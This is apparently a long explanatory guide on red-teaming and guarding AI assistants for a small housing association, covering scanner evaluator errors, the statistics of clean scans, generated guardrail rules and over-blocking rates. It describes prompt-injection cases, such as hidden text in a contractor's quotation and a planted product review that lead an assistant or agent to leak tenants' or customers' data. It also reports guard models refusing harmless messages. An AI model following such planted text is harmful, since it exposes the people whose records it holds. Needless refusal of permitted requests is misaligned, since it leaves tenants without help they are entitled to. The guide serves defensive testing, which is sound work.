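Evaluators make more errors on some real models than on others. Chouldechova and colleagues cite earlier researchers whose judges often mistook a distinctive kind of safe reply from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Knowing an evaluator's overall accuracy doesn't solve this. In an example from the same paper, half of all attacks succeed against each of two systems and the evaluator is right 80% of the time for both, yet the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. The same problem can arise when an operator scans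 one system before and after adding rules, if the rules change how it words its refusals.

Anyone who knows the sensitivity and specificity can work backwards to the true rate with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, and which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to language models:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

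For Assistant B, this gives (0.191 + 0.88 − 1) ÷ (0.63 + 0.88 − 1), or about 14%. Sensitivity and specificity are difficult to find. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes how to estimate them from a sample of replies that people have labelled. The office manager could label some replies better than any outsider, because she knows which names belong to tenants, but she probably couldn't say whether a piece of code would work as malware. If only three of her 200 replies are successful attacks, they are too few to estimate sensitivity with any confidence.

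*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction becomes unreliable when the evaluator is weak. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.55, the correction divides by 0.10, so each percentage point of error in the observed rate becomes ten in the result.

Scores from different tools may not measure the same thing. Some tools report the share of attempts that succeed, and others report the share of goals that an attacker reaches after many attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study that reported success rates of 89% for a new jailbreak method and 31% for an older one. The new method had 392 tries at each request, and the older one had a single try. A request with a 1% chance of working on each try has about a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so the comparison is weak evidence about which method is better.

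The score also depends on the prompts. In a set of 160 supposedly harmful requests from another study, Chouldechova and colleagues found one for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged only one of the ten requests about politics a clear violation of OpenAI's policy. A model gets a worse score for helpfully answering such requests, even when there is nothing wrong with answering them.

### What a clean scan proves

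If a scan of the association's assistant makes 100 attempts and none succeeds, the result is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%. This assumes that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. At a 3% success rate, the chance that all 100 fail is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, and statisticians conventionally treat a result as compatible with a rate unless it would occur less than 5% of the time.

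Even a 3% success rate matters, because attackers can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. At 3%, 50 attempts give an attacker a 78% chance of at least one success, and typing 50 chatbot messages takes perhaps an hour.

That calculation assumes an evaluator that never misses a success. If its sensitivity is 0.63, the same clean scan is compatible with a true success rate of about 4.7%, which gives 50 attempts about a 91% chance of at least one success. Usually nobody knows the sensitivity. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which studies automatic judges of agents that carry out transactions, concludes that a 0% rate from a judge of unknown quality puts no limit on the true rate unless people also check some of the replies.

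A larger scan is more reassuring, but less so if the attacker also automates. With a perfect evaluator, a thousand clean attempts would lower the highest success rate compatible with the scan to about 0.3%. At that rate, 50 attempts would succeed at least once only 14% of the time, but an attacker using a script to make 1,000 attempts would succeed at least once about 95% of the time. Limiting how many messages one visitor can send would therefore make a clean scan more reassuring, by keeping the attacker closer to 50 attempts than to 1,000.

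Scanner prompts are also rarely independent. If the 100 attempts are ten attacks, each worded ten ways, and all the wordings of an attack succeed or fail together, the scan provides only ten independent results. Even if all ten attacks fail, that is compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%.

Someone who looks only at the success rate per attempt can badly underestimate how often persistent attackers win. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from the security company Dreadnode on 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people at 30 practice challenges, in which players try to make a protected model reveal a secret or break its rules. Only 1.97% of attempts succeeded, but players eventually solved 48.79% of the challenges they tried. The challenges were designed to be solvable, so a real assistant may be harder to break.

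Real attackers read each reply and adjust their next message, rather than picking prompts at random from a scanner's list. *AutoPI* (2026), a paper on automated prompt injection, cites earlier tests of twelve defences against jailbreaks and injections. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the twelve, but most let through more than 90% of attacks once the attacker adapted to them. Some scanners, including Fujitsu's, also adapt their prompts, so a clean result from one of them is better evidence than a clean result from a fixed list.

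An attacker needs only one prompt that works. If a scan reports 1% because one prompt in 100 succeeded, someone who knows that prompt may succeed nearly every time. A dishonest contractor who learns that white text works in one quotation will put it in all of them. The list of successful attacks is therefore more useful to an operator than the percentage, because it shows what to fix.

### A model without its files and tools

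A scan of a model on its own doesn't cover the association's files, its calendar or the permissions of the account that connects them. The model may refuse every hostile message a user types and still follow an instruction in a stored quotation. Conversely, a model that agrees to cancel somebody's booking does no harm if its account can't cancel anything.

*GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to test scanners on complete applications, using 46 attack scenarios and ten existing open-source agents, including an email assistant, a banking assistant and an online shop. In one scenario, the attacker is an outside seller who can only submit a product review. The seller tries to make a customer's shopping assistant email the customer's account and order details to the seller. This attack closely resembles the contractor's trick with the quotation.

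The software for that scenario checks whether an attack worked by searching the outgoing email for the customer's real data. It ignores the assistant's reply, because the assistant might say "I have sent the details" without sending anything, or send them without mentioning it. An evaluator that reads only the reply would be wrong in both cases.

Zhou and colleagues also point out that when a scanner finds no violation, either the agent resisted the attacks or the scanner never reached the weakness. An attack message may have timed out, or the agent may never have opened the document that contained it. The total doesn't show these failures unless the scanner also reports how many attacks reached the agent. Zhou and colleagues have so far published only preliminary case studies of one scanner, promptfoo, so buyers can't yet use their work to determine which product is best.

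For the housing association, a comparable test would start with a copy of the assistant, its files and the calendar. A tester would add a quotation with hidden text, ask about a cold radiator, and then look in the calendar for the tenant's phone number. The tester would then restore the files and calendar so that one attack didn't affect the next. The association would also have to decide who may see what, because without those rules the tester couldn't call a disclosure a violation.

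### Automated and human testers

An operator who doubts the scanner could hire people to attack the system. *Render Before Reading* (2026), a paper on a defence against prompt injection, reports that seven experts from a specialist company spent 144 hours on attacks for about $20,000, or roughly $140 an hour. They submitted 2,894 attack strategies, and 386 worked against at least one model, at a cost of about $52 each. An organisation with 30 staff could perhaps afford a day of this work, but not a month.

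In Dreadnode's data, attackers who used scripts solved 69.5% of the challenges they tried, compared with 47.6% for those who worked by hand. Manual attackers were about five times as fast on some tasks that needed creative reasoning. The comparison has weaknesses. Mulla and colleagues had to infer who was using a script from the timing and content of messages, partly with the help of language models, and they counted people who mixed scripts with manual work as automated. People who write scripts probably also have more experience to begin with. Dreadnode also offers automated testing as a service.

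OpenAI's results from July 2026 are stronger. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to attack other models by rewarding it whenever an attack worked, while the defending models learned to resist. They then tested it on scenarios from a public prompt-injection challenge, and it found working attacks in more of them than the human competitors had. GPT-5.5, an ordinary model, roughly matched the people when it had a single attack and did better when it could test its attacks on the target first.

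OpenAI ran this comparison itself, and used about as much computing power to train GPT-Red as it uses for some of its largest training runs of that kind. Scanners that a small organisation can buy are unlikely to be as good. The scenarios also specified a goal and where to put the attack, so the comparison doesn't show whether GPT-Red would have worked out what was worth attacking on its own.

People may still have an advantage in choosing targets. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) compares the instructions that earlier projects gave to human and automated testers. Human testers could use their judgement to turn a description of the situation into an attack, whereas automated testers needed detailed instructions but could work through any interface. A person who hears that the association keeps arrears letters next to repair reports will think of asking about the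 neighbour's rent, but a scanner will do so only if somebody has given it information about the letters.

People and automated systems also miss different attacks. According to *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025), people often fail to find the strings of odd characters that some software discovers, while automated systems didn't discover on their own such tricks as putting a request in the past tense or splitting it into harmless pieces. The finding about automated systems may be out of date now that developers train models specifically to attack.

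No fair overall ranking exists, and *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) explains why one is hard to make. Human attackers range from beginners to experts, so their average performance is a poor guide to what a skilled one could do. Each automated attempt also costs almost nothing, so even a low success rate may add up to many successes. It probably makes sense for a small operator to run a scanner after every change and have a person spend a few hours on attacks specific to that organisation. An office manager with no security training can list what a nosy neighbour or a dishonest contractor would want, and a tester or scanner can try to get it.

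### A minimum standard for evaluators

Brokman and colleagues propose that regulators set quality standards for scanners and test the evaluators separately from the attacks. If an evaluator's accuracy on some type of attack falls below a threshold, the scanner shouldn't qualify for that type, even if its test suite includes hundreds of such attacks. They also suggest a shared platform where developers could upload and compare their scanners.

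The figures from Erez and colleagues give a rough idea of the effect. With an example threshold of 80%, garak's own evaluators would fail in 12 of the 22 categories and Grok would fail in five. An operator who used the better of the two for each category would still lack a good enough judge for three: controversial topics, attacks in encoded text, and attempts to make the model produce malicious web code.

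Overall accuracy is a poor choice for the threshold, though. If only three attacks in 100 succeed, an evaluator that always reports failure is 97% accurate and misses every success. It would pass the test and produce a clean scan every time. A standard would have to set separate minimums for sensitivity and specificity, and require both to be measured on replies that people have labelled. For any type of attack where the evaluator missed either minimum, the scanner could then show "not reliably tested" instead of a percentage, which an office manager could understand without knowing how the evaluator works.

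## Can software write the guardrail rules?

Suppose a scan finds 40 attacks that work against the housing association's assistant. The office manager needs guardrail rules to stop them, but she probably can't write any herself. Software can write the rules either from the attacks or from a statement of what the organisation wants, such as "tenants may see only their own records".

A receptionist who knows the tenants can easily apply that sentence. Software needs the identity of the person asking, the record they want and the name of the tenant it belongs to. The association's login system can confirm who is asking, and its tenant database should show who owns each record. A guardrail that reads only the conversation can only infer both from what people type.

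### Policy documents turned into instructions

In one method, a language model checks every message, following instructions that software writes from the organisation's existing documents. *Policy-as-Prompt* describes such a system, which Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) developed at the data-storage company Pure Storage. A language model reads an application's design documents and code and picks out the sentences that set security rules. It sorts them into requests to accept, requests to reject, replies to allow and replies to forbid, and a second model checks the sorting. The software then adds examples from the documents and writes two sets of instructions, one for checking requests and one for checking replies.

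It might turn the sentence about tenants' records into one instruction to accept "When is my boiler being repaired?" and another to reject any reply that contains a different tenant's address or debts. The checking model labels each message as allowed or forbidden and gives a short reason. Ordinary software then lets the message through, blocks it or raises an alert. But if a visitor writes "I'm in Flat 14, what do I owe?", the checking model treats this as a tenant asking about their own rent, unless somebody has also given it the visitor's verified identity.

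Kholkar and Ahuja tried the method on two internal company systems, one for human resources and one for security operations. They compared the generated rules with policies that security engineers had written for each system. The best of the four models they report on, OpenAI's o1, found 53.3% of the engineers' requirements for the human resources system and 19.4% for security operations. None of the other three found more than 17.8% for either. All four models are at least a year old, and current ones may find more.

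A missing rule is hard to notice, because a reviewer sees only the rules in the draft. In Kholkar and Ahuja's trial, security engineers reviewed the instructions, asked for small changes and then put them into use. An engineer who knows what such a policy normally contains might notice that a rule is missing. The office manager would probably approve the draft because the rules in it look sensible.

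Kholkar and Ahuja also tested how well a model applied the finished instructions, using 100 requests and 100 replies for each system. GPT-4o judged between 68% and 73% of them correctly. They consider this good enough for a first line of defence that passes unclear cases to a person. In one of their examples, the human resources checker blocks the message "My address is 21 Victoria St" because it contains personal information. A tenant reporting a leak has to send the same kind of message, so the association couldn't simply borrow another organisation's instructions.

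### Guard models that read the policy directly

A guard model is a language model trained to judge whether a conversation breaks safety rules. Older ones check for a fixed list of harms, but configurable guard models accept a policy in ordinary language along with each conversation. The office manager could paste in her sentence about tenants' records without needing software to translate it, and edit the text when the policy changed.

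This works only if the model applies the policy it receives. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested that with 1,000 conversations and three policies for each. The models had to list every rule that a conversation broke. In the simplest policies, each rule stands alone. The middle level adds exceptions and extra conditions. For the association, an exception might let a daughter see her mother's records if the mother has given written permission. At the hardest level, the policy uses invented concepts, so a model can't rely on what it learned about safety in training.

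The researchers tested ten leading general models and five guard models. Only two of the guard models could read a whole policy and list the broken rules, so the researchers also ran a version of the test in which the model judges one rule at a time. The table gives the share of conversations in which each model listed exactly the right rules.

| Model and method | Separate rules | With exceptions and conditions | With invented concepts |
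|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B (a guard model), whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

These scores understate how well the models judge individual rules, because a single mistake anywhere in the policy counts as a failure. The simplest policies contain about 16 rules. If mistakes were independent, a model that judged each rule correctly 96% of the time would get all 16 right in 52% of conversations (0.96¹⁶). The middle policies have about 29 rules, so GPT-5.5's drop to 35.3% may come mostly from their length. The guard model's drop to 2.0% is too large to come mostly from length. It did much better when it judged one rule at a time, which suggests that a small operator with a guard model should keep the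 policy short and check each rule separately, even though separate checks cost more.

Language models wrote and labelled most of the test material. Experts who reviewed a sample agreed with over 90% of the labels, so some of the models' apparent mistakes may be labelling errors.

Zhang and colleagues found that models often reacted to a familiar phrase without checking whether the rule applied. A common error with exceptions was to apply one because a few words resembled its condition, even though the rest of the conversation showed that it didn't apply. For example, if a caller tells the association's assistant "my mother said it's fine", a guard model could treat that as the written permission the policy requires.

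A guard model may also give the right verdict for the wrong reason. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) took conversations that broke a rule and deleted only that rule from the policy. A model that follows the policy should then find no violation. The guard model DynaGuard-8B changed its verdict in only 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a smaller general model, did so in 64%, and in 82% when it reasoned before answering. Changing only the order of the rules lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%. Li and colleagues offer a rival guard model, so they had a reason to look for such faults, but the deletion test is simple enough for others to repeat.

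So editing the text may not change what the association's guardrail does. If the manager decides to let people in a shared house see each other's repair bookings, and deletes the rule against it, the guard model may still block them from doing so.

### Policies translated into code

A policy engine permits or refuses actions by fixed rules, without asking a language model. It can take the user's identity from the login system and the record's owner from the database, so a visitor can't influence it by claiming to live in Flat 14. Somebody has to write its rules in a formal language, such as Rego, which the open-source engine Open Policy Agent uses, or Cedar, which comes from Amazon's cloud business. A language model can do that writing once, in advance. In simplified Rego, the association's sentence might become:

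```
allow if {
    input.subject.role == "tenant"
    input.action == "view"
    input.resource.type == "record"
    input.resource.owner == input.subject.id
}
```

The engine allows the request only if all four lines are true. The last line requires the person asking to own the record.

This rule works only if every record is labelled with its owner. The association's database probably lists an owner for each rent account, but the folder of old correspondence doesn't, so somebody would have to label the letters. The engine also has to apply the rule before the assistant opens a record, because a rule about opening records can't stop the model from quoting a neighbour's letter that is already in its input.

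*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) describes software that translates policies into Cedar. One language model writes rules from the agent's instructions, the descriptions of its tools and the organisation's policy documents. Ordinary software then checks the rules for faulty grammar, unknown fields and contradictions, and another language model judges whether they match the original text. The first model revises the rules using the results of both checks.

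Mondl and colleagues at the company Sondera tested this on an agent that reads and updates medical records. Earlier researchers had written an 88-rule policy for that agent and turned 23 of the rules into code by hand. The new software covered more of the policy, but the team also had a model copy some restrictions from the earlier code because the policy text didn't contain them.

The team replayed recordings of the agent at work and counted how many runs the Cedar rules would have blocked. On ordinary tasks with no attacker, the rules blocked 253 of the 259 runs in which the agent tried to change a record. Mondl and colleagues treat the high rate as evidence of broader coverage. It could equally mean that the rules would block nearly all the agent's useful work, and the team didn't measure whether the agent could still do its job. Two of the rules that fired most often require the agent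 to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation before any change. A live agent could ask for confirmation and try again, which can't happen when a recording is replayed.

The housing association would need to settle this before using such rules, because adding a booking changes the calendar. A policy that blocked 98% of bookings would be very secure, but tenants would go back to using the telephone.

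### A rule that runs and grants the wrong access

If the last line of the Rego rule is missing, the remaining three still form a valid rule, but it lets any tenant view any tenant's record. The engine reports no error because it checks only the conditions in the rule, not whether one was left out. Tenants can still look up their own records, so the mistake shows only when someone requests another tenant's record.

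In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, Apple researchers Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) measured how often language models make this kind of mistake. They took 372 access rules in ordinary English from an existing collection and had Anthropic's Claude translate them into Rego, both with a single request per rule and with software that broke the work into steps and checked the results.

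The longer process first extracts the decision (allow or deny), the person, the action, the resource, any condition and any purpose from the sentence. For the association's sentence, these would be allow, tenant, view, record and "their own", with no purpose. The software compares these parts with a list of the organisation's terms, and Claude writes the rule using only those terms. Other programs check the rule's grammar and style and return any errors to Claude for correction, up to three times. Finally, the software generates test requests that the rule should allow or refuse.

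Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy added two checks for missing conditions. If the English sentence contains a phrase such as "their own records", the software looks for a line in the rule that compares the owner with the user. If the sentence contains a status such as "pending", it looks for a line about status. When the line is missing, the software prompts Claude to add it.

With a single request, Claude omitted the ownership condition in three of the five rules that needed one (60%) and the status condition in four of nine (44%). With the longer process, it omitted neither. These samples are very small, and no omissions in five rules is still compatible with a true omission rate of up to 45%, by the same calculation that applies to a clean scan. The experiment also changed the whole process at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the two added checks.

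Overall, the longer process produced a rule that passed every test for 50.3% of the 372 sentences, compared with 15.3% for the single request. Most of this gap arose because the single request produced a rule for only 77 sentences. Of those 77, 74.0% got a rule that passed every test from the single request, and 90.9% did from the longer process. In a system that refuses access by default, a missing rule usually causes inconvenience by turning away someone who should have access. A rule that lacks a condition is more dangerous because it can grant access to someone who should be refused.

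Omitted conditions are one of four silent mistakes that Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy describe. Each has an equivalent at the housing association:

| Intention | What the faulty rule does |
|---|---|
| Tenants may see their own records | Lets tenants see all tenants' records |
| The contractor assigned to a repair may see the tenant's phone number | Lets every contractor see it |
| Contractors may not see arrears | Contains only a general default of refusal, so another rule that opens tenant files to contractors also opens the arrears |
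| Anyone not covered by a rule gets no access | Returns no answer for such people, which the assistant's software may treat as permission |

The added checks don't cover conditions about time or purpose, such as "during office hours" or "for arranging repairs". They also depend on wording. If the office manager wrote "tenants must not see their neighbours' files", a check that searches for phrases like "their own" might not run. Checking the code also can't show whether the database still lists a former tenant as the owner, or whether "records" includes a flat's repair history from before the current tenant moved in.

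The generated tests can miss the same mistakes, because the software builds them from the same extracted parts as the rule. If the extraction step drops a condition, both the rule and its tests will lack it. When a request that the rule should refuse meets all of the rule's conditions, the software also alters the request until the rule refuses it. Suppose the ownership line is missing and the test has one tenant asking for another's record. The faulty rule would allow the request, so the software could change the test user from a tenant to a stranger, whom the rule would refuse, and the test would pass. The separate ownership check should catch this omission, but no similar check covers a missing "during office hours" condition.

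Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy acknowledge that passing the tests doesn't prove a rule matches the original intention. They plan to separate test writing from rule writing, and they recommend human checks where security is critical. For this rule, the office manager could do a useful check without reading code, by logging in as one test tenant and asking for another's record.

### Rules that weigh probabilities

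Some policies depend on what a message means, which a policy engine can't determine from a login and a database. *PL-Guard* (Chatterji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits this work between a language model and a logic program. The model estimates the probability that simple statements are true, such as "the request is harmful" or "the reply refuses", and the logic program combines these probabilities according to fixed rules.

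For the association, one rule could be that a reply is unsafe if it contains a personal record and the record belongs to someone other than the user. If the model gives each statement a probability of 0.9 and the program treats them as independent, the probability that the reply is unsafe is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. This is above the system's threshold of 0.5, so the assistant must refuse or rewrite the reply. But if a visitor convincingly claims to live in Flat 14, the model might give the second statement a probability of only 0.2. The result is then 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and the reply is sent. The program applies the rule correctly in both cases, but in the second it uses a bad estimate from the model.

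In a similar case from the experiment, a user asked how to obtain another person's official record. The model gave a probability of 0.060 that the request was harmful and 0.107 that the reply was. The program multiplied them and got 0.006, so the system kept the original reply. That reply directed the user to the appropriate government office, which Chatterji and colleagues consider arguably safe, although the test labels the request unsafe. They suggest adding statements about other people's records and about whether the user has permission. Because the system shows each probability, a reviewer could find the wrong estimate more easily than if the model gave only a verdict.

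The researchers used a standard test with 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones. Without protection, the assistant gave harmful help with 22.0% of the unsafe requests. PL-Guard reduced this to 0.5% (one request), and an ordinary language model acting as judge reduced it to 6.0%. However, PL-Guard refused or needlessly limited its answers to 14.4% of the safe requests, compared with 5.2% for the judge.

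These results provide little evidence about whether software can write such rules unaided. Chatterji and colleagues designed the system so that a language model could translate the policy, but for the experiment they wrote the policies by hand with help from GPT-5.5 and checked them. They also found that adding detail by increasing the number of statements from four to 16 reduced both kinds of error, but increasing it to 24 brought no further improvement.

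### Rules written from attacks

Fujitsu's tool and others like it base their rules on the attacks that worked in a scan. Suppose the association's assistant names tenants who are behind with their rent when a user asks for a bedtime story about them. The software might write a rule that blocks requests for stories about tenants, which is too narrow because the next attacker can ask for a song. It might also write a rule that blocks any message naming another tenant, but this would stop someone from reporting that water is coming through Mrs Patel's ceiling. The attack doesn't include the policy that tenants may see only their own records, so the software has to guess how broad the rule should be. If the scan never asks for a neighbour's record, the software won't write a rule about it.

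Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety*, built EVOLVE, a system that also writes rules from individual cases. When an agent receives a request that looks risky, a language model writes a small program, called a guardrail tool, to detect the danger. The tool reads the user's request and the agent's planned action and reports whether it has found a risk. EVOLVE merges the tool with similar ones from earlier cases and keeps it for later use.

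The tools receive these two pieces of text, but no verified identity. One published example, meant to protect private data, searches the planned action for phrases such as "bypass security" and "hide confidential", and for attempts to copy material to places such as a public folder. If an agent planned only to open the file for Flat 14, the search would find no match.

Generated tools can also contain security flaws. Yang and colleagues instructed the models to avoid ten common weaknesses, including writing sensitive information to log files. Even so, on average more than 20% of the tools that DeepSeek and GPT-4o wrote had at least one of them. Among GPT-4o's tools for smart-home and similar devices, 50% did. A flaw in a guardrail can be particularly harmful because the guardrail reads everything that passes through the system. If the association's privacy tool logged the messages it checked,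 it would create a second record of tenants' debts and illnesses.

EVOLVE therefore uses a language model to audit each new tool for the ten weaknesses. The model repairs a faulty tool up to three times, and the system discards any tool that still fails. In programming tasks, this cut the share of DeepSeek's tools that had flaws from 44.8% to 8.2%.

Because a language model also measured those shares, Yang and colleagues asked four security researchers to inspect samples of the tools without seeing the model's verdicts. The reviewers agreed with the audit on 91% to 94% of tools before repair and 96% to 98% afterwards. As with a scanner's evaluator, high overall agreement can hide missed flaws. Across the three samples from before repair, the reviewers found 86 flawed tools among 360, of which the audit had missed 12 (14%). After repair, they found 26 among another 360, of which the audit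 had missed six (23%). The miss rate may have risen because the flaws that survive repair are harder to spot.

A separate check of both the audit and the system's final decisions used equal numbers of safe and unsafe cases. Agreement with human experts was only 80% to 83%.

The audit looks for weaknesses in the code and doesn't test whether a tool enforces the right policy. One of EVOLVE's tools is meant to stop agents from emailing health information without protection. Its first version allows an email containing health information if the planned action includes a word such as "encrypt" or "secure". The repaired version fixes a logging flaw and tidies the list of words but keeps the same test, so an agent that plans to "send a secure email" passes even if nothing encrypts the message.

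### Retesting rules on the attacks that produced them

An operator who reruns a scan after software has written rules from its results will almost certainly see a better score, because the software wrote the rules to stop those same attacks. The improvement against those attacks is real, but the assistant may be nearly as weak as before against different ones.

An invented example shows how large the difference could be. A scanner has 200 attack prompts, 20 for each of ten types. The software writes rules using seven of the types, and the association sets aside the attacks of the other three, which are called held-out attacks.

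| Invented figures | Successes before the rules | Successes after the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 140 attacks used to write the rules | 28 (20%) | 2 (1.4%) |
| 60 held-out attacks | 12 (20%) | 8 (13.3%) |

A dashboard based on the first row would show that the rules had stopped 93% of the successful attacks. The held-out row shows a reduction of a third, which is a much better guide to how the rules will perform against types of attack that weren't in the scan.

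For this to work, the association has to separate the attacks by type. If it picked 60 of the 200 prompts at random, most would be rewordings of attacks the software had already used, and the rules would probably stop those too. The association also has to set the test attacks aside before the software writes any rules, so the supplier must offer this option or provide a fresh set of attacks afterwards.

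Chance can exaggerate the improvement further. Language models often give different replies to the same prompt, so an attack may work on one attempt and fail on the next. Suppose 40 prompts each work half the time, so about 20 succeed in the first scan. If the software then retests only those 20, about 10 will fail even if it has changed nothing. The operator can measure this effect by repeating the test with the new rules switched off.

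If the evaluator wrongly records a successful attack as failed, the software writes no rule against it. On the retest, the same evaluator repeats the mistake, so the attack still doesn't appear in the score. Testing with held-out attacks doesn't correct this unless a person or a different evaluator judges the replies.

Yang and colleagues appear to have run a test of this closed kind. They froze the tools that EVOLVE had written while working through 252 cases, then apparently tested them on the same 252 cases. A model judged 78.2% of the cases correctly with the tools and 62.7% without them. Almost all of the gain came from fewer false alarms, since the model already caught 98% of the dangerous cases without the tools. This shows that the tools help with cases like those that produced them, but measuring how well they transfer would require a new set of cases. In another experiment, the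 researchers disguised 50 risky cases with translation, jailbreaks and other kinds of rewording, and EVOLVE still recognised at least 92% of them under the three methods the text gives figures for. That is a harder test than repeating the original prompts, although the underlying dangers came from the same collection.

Held-out attacks also stop being a fair test once they have been used to write rules. If the association sees that eight of the 60 got through and asks the software for rules against those eight, the next test on the same 60 will overstate the protection as much as the first row of the table does. The association would then need new attacks, and the office manager's list of what a nosy neighbour might ask could supply some that no supplier's software has already used.

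## Do guardrails hold in daily use, and what do they block by mistake?

Testing a guardrail on held-out attacks measures how many it misses. But almost all messages in daily use are ordinary, so an operator also needs to know how many of those the guardrail blocks by mistake.

A filter can miss an attack, or it can over-block by refusing a legitimate message. Many filters score each message from 0 to 1 for how much it resembles an attack, and block everything above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate messages.

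Suppose a tenant of the housing association writes, "Ignore my last message, the leak is in the bathroom." The filter scores this at 0.7, because many attacks contain an instruction to ignore earlier text. The hidden line in the dishonest contractor's quotation is worded more carefully and scores 0.6. A threshold of 0.5 blocks both texts, 0.65 blocks only the tenant's message, and 0.8 blocks neither. No threshold blocks only the attack, so the association would need a filter that scores the attack higher than the tenant's message.

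### When attacks are rare

Suppose the assistant receives 10,000 messages, and 10 of them are attacks. The filter catches 90% of attacks and wrongly blocks 2% of everything else. It stops nine attacks, but it also blocks about 200 of the 9,990 legitimate messages:

share of blocks that are attacks = (0.90 × 10) ÷ (0.90 × 10 + 0.02 × 9,990) ≈ 4%

The share of blocks that are correct depends heavily on how common attacks are. If 100 of the 10,000 messages were attacks, about 31% of the blocks would be correct. If a supplier tested the same filter on equal numbers of attacks and ordinary messages, about 98% would be correct. An operator who sees only the supplier's test will expect nearly every blocked message to be an attack.

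At 40 messages a day, the association would take about eight months to receive 10,000. The filter would block roughly six messages a week, and about one a month would be a real attack. The office manager could probably read six messages a week, but she would see about 22 false alarms for every attack and might soon stop reading carefully. She also wouldn't find the tenth attack among the blocked messages, because the filter let it through.

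If nobody reads the blocked messages, those blocked by mistake stay blocked, and the harm depends on what the tenant sees. If the assistant replies with the number of the repairs line, a tenant whose report was wrongly blocked has to phone instead. If it says only that it can't help with that request, a tenant with water coming through the ceiling may wait for a plumber without realising that none has been booked.

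Several blocks from one visitor are better evidence of an attack than a single block. If the filter's mistakes are independent, the chance that it blocks at least three of five messages is about 1 in 13,000 for a legitimate visitor and over 99% for a visitor whose five messages are all attacks. The association could therefore have the assistant alert the manager only at a visitor's third block. But mistakes often aren't independent. If the filter blocks a tenant's report of a gas smell, the tenant will reword it and try again, which looks much like an attacker trying different wordings.

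Agents make over-blocking worse because the filter may check several texts for each request. To book one repair, the assistant might read the tenant's message, two passages from the handbook, the contractor's calendar and a confirmation from the booking system. If the filter wrongly blocks 2% of such texts, it has about a 10% chance (1 − 0.98⁵) of interrupting a legitimate booking.

### Error rates in published tests

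Some published over-blocking rates are well below 2%. *GuardrailAgent* (2026), which presents a new defence against jailbreaks, also tests existing filters on a set of harmless prompts. Llama Guard 4 wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, PromptGuard 0.6% and OpenAI's Moderation filter 2.2%. At 0.1%, the association's filter would block only ten legitimate messages in 10,000, and nearly half of its blocks would be real attacks if it still caught 90% of attacks. However, in the same paper's test on one chat model, the best existing defence caught only 72%.

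The same filter can also do much worse on other material. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tests guard models against the written policies of different fields. On average, Llama Guard 4 wrongly flagged 38% of the harmless material related to the rules of FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers, and the older Llama Guard 2 wrongly flagged 75%. ShieldGemma, Google's guard model, wrongly flagged none of it, but *TRACE* (2026), which compares 18 guard models on a different collection, reports severe over-blocking by ShieldGemma.

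The rate of over-blocking means little without the rate of missed attacks, because a filter that lets everything through will never block harmless text. In *TRACE*, PolyGuard-8B (a guard model unrelated to the test with the similar name) had one of the more balanced results, missing 9.6% of unsafe prompts and wrongly flagging 9.1% of safe ones. At those rates, it would stop about nine attacks and over 900 legitimate messages among the association's 10,000.

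Some users encounter these mistakes more often than others. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports results for NotInject, a collection of harmless prompts that contain words typical of attacks. The guard model Granite wrongly flagged 1.8% of prompts with one such word and 10.6% of those with three. Two other guard models showed a smaller rise, and two flagged none of the prompts. There are only about 113 prompts of each kind, so Granite's rise is from two mistakes to 12. Still, a tenant who writes at length about threats from a neighbour may be wrongly flagged far more often than the average suggests.

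Stored documents can cause the same problem. In *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), a set of combined defences interfered with 5.7% of harmless retrievals. Most of these involved text that sounded like instructions, such as technical documentation. The association's boiler manuals could be affected too, since they consist largely of instructions.

Checking the model's reply as well as the request can reduce such mistakes. *SoK* (2025), a comparison of jailbreak guardrails, found consistently fewer false positives when the same detection model checked both. For example, the reply "I've changed the location to the bathroom" makes it much clearer that the tenant's "Ignore my last message" is harmless. But a check on the final reply comes too late if an agent has already sent an email or made a booking.

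### Filters inside agents

The most useful recent comparison for an operator with an agent is *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026), from a Japanese university. Liu tested 15 detectors, which are small models that look for prompt injection, and two general language models used as judges. Liu offers no competing defence.

Liu used two collections of simulated tasks for agents. AgentDojo covers office work, travel, banking and messaging, and τ-bench covers customer service for a retailer and an airline. For each task, Liu ran the correct sequence of tool calls without a language model and recorded what the tools returned. Nobody had tampered with these results, so anything a detector flagged was a false alarm. Liu then planted attacks in the data, ran the same calls again and labelled every text that changed as an injection. In τ-bench, the attacks were in product names, which an outside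 seller could write, just as the contractor writes his own quotation.

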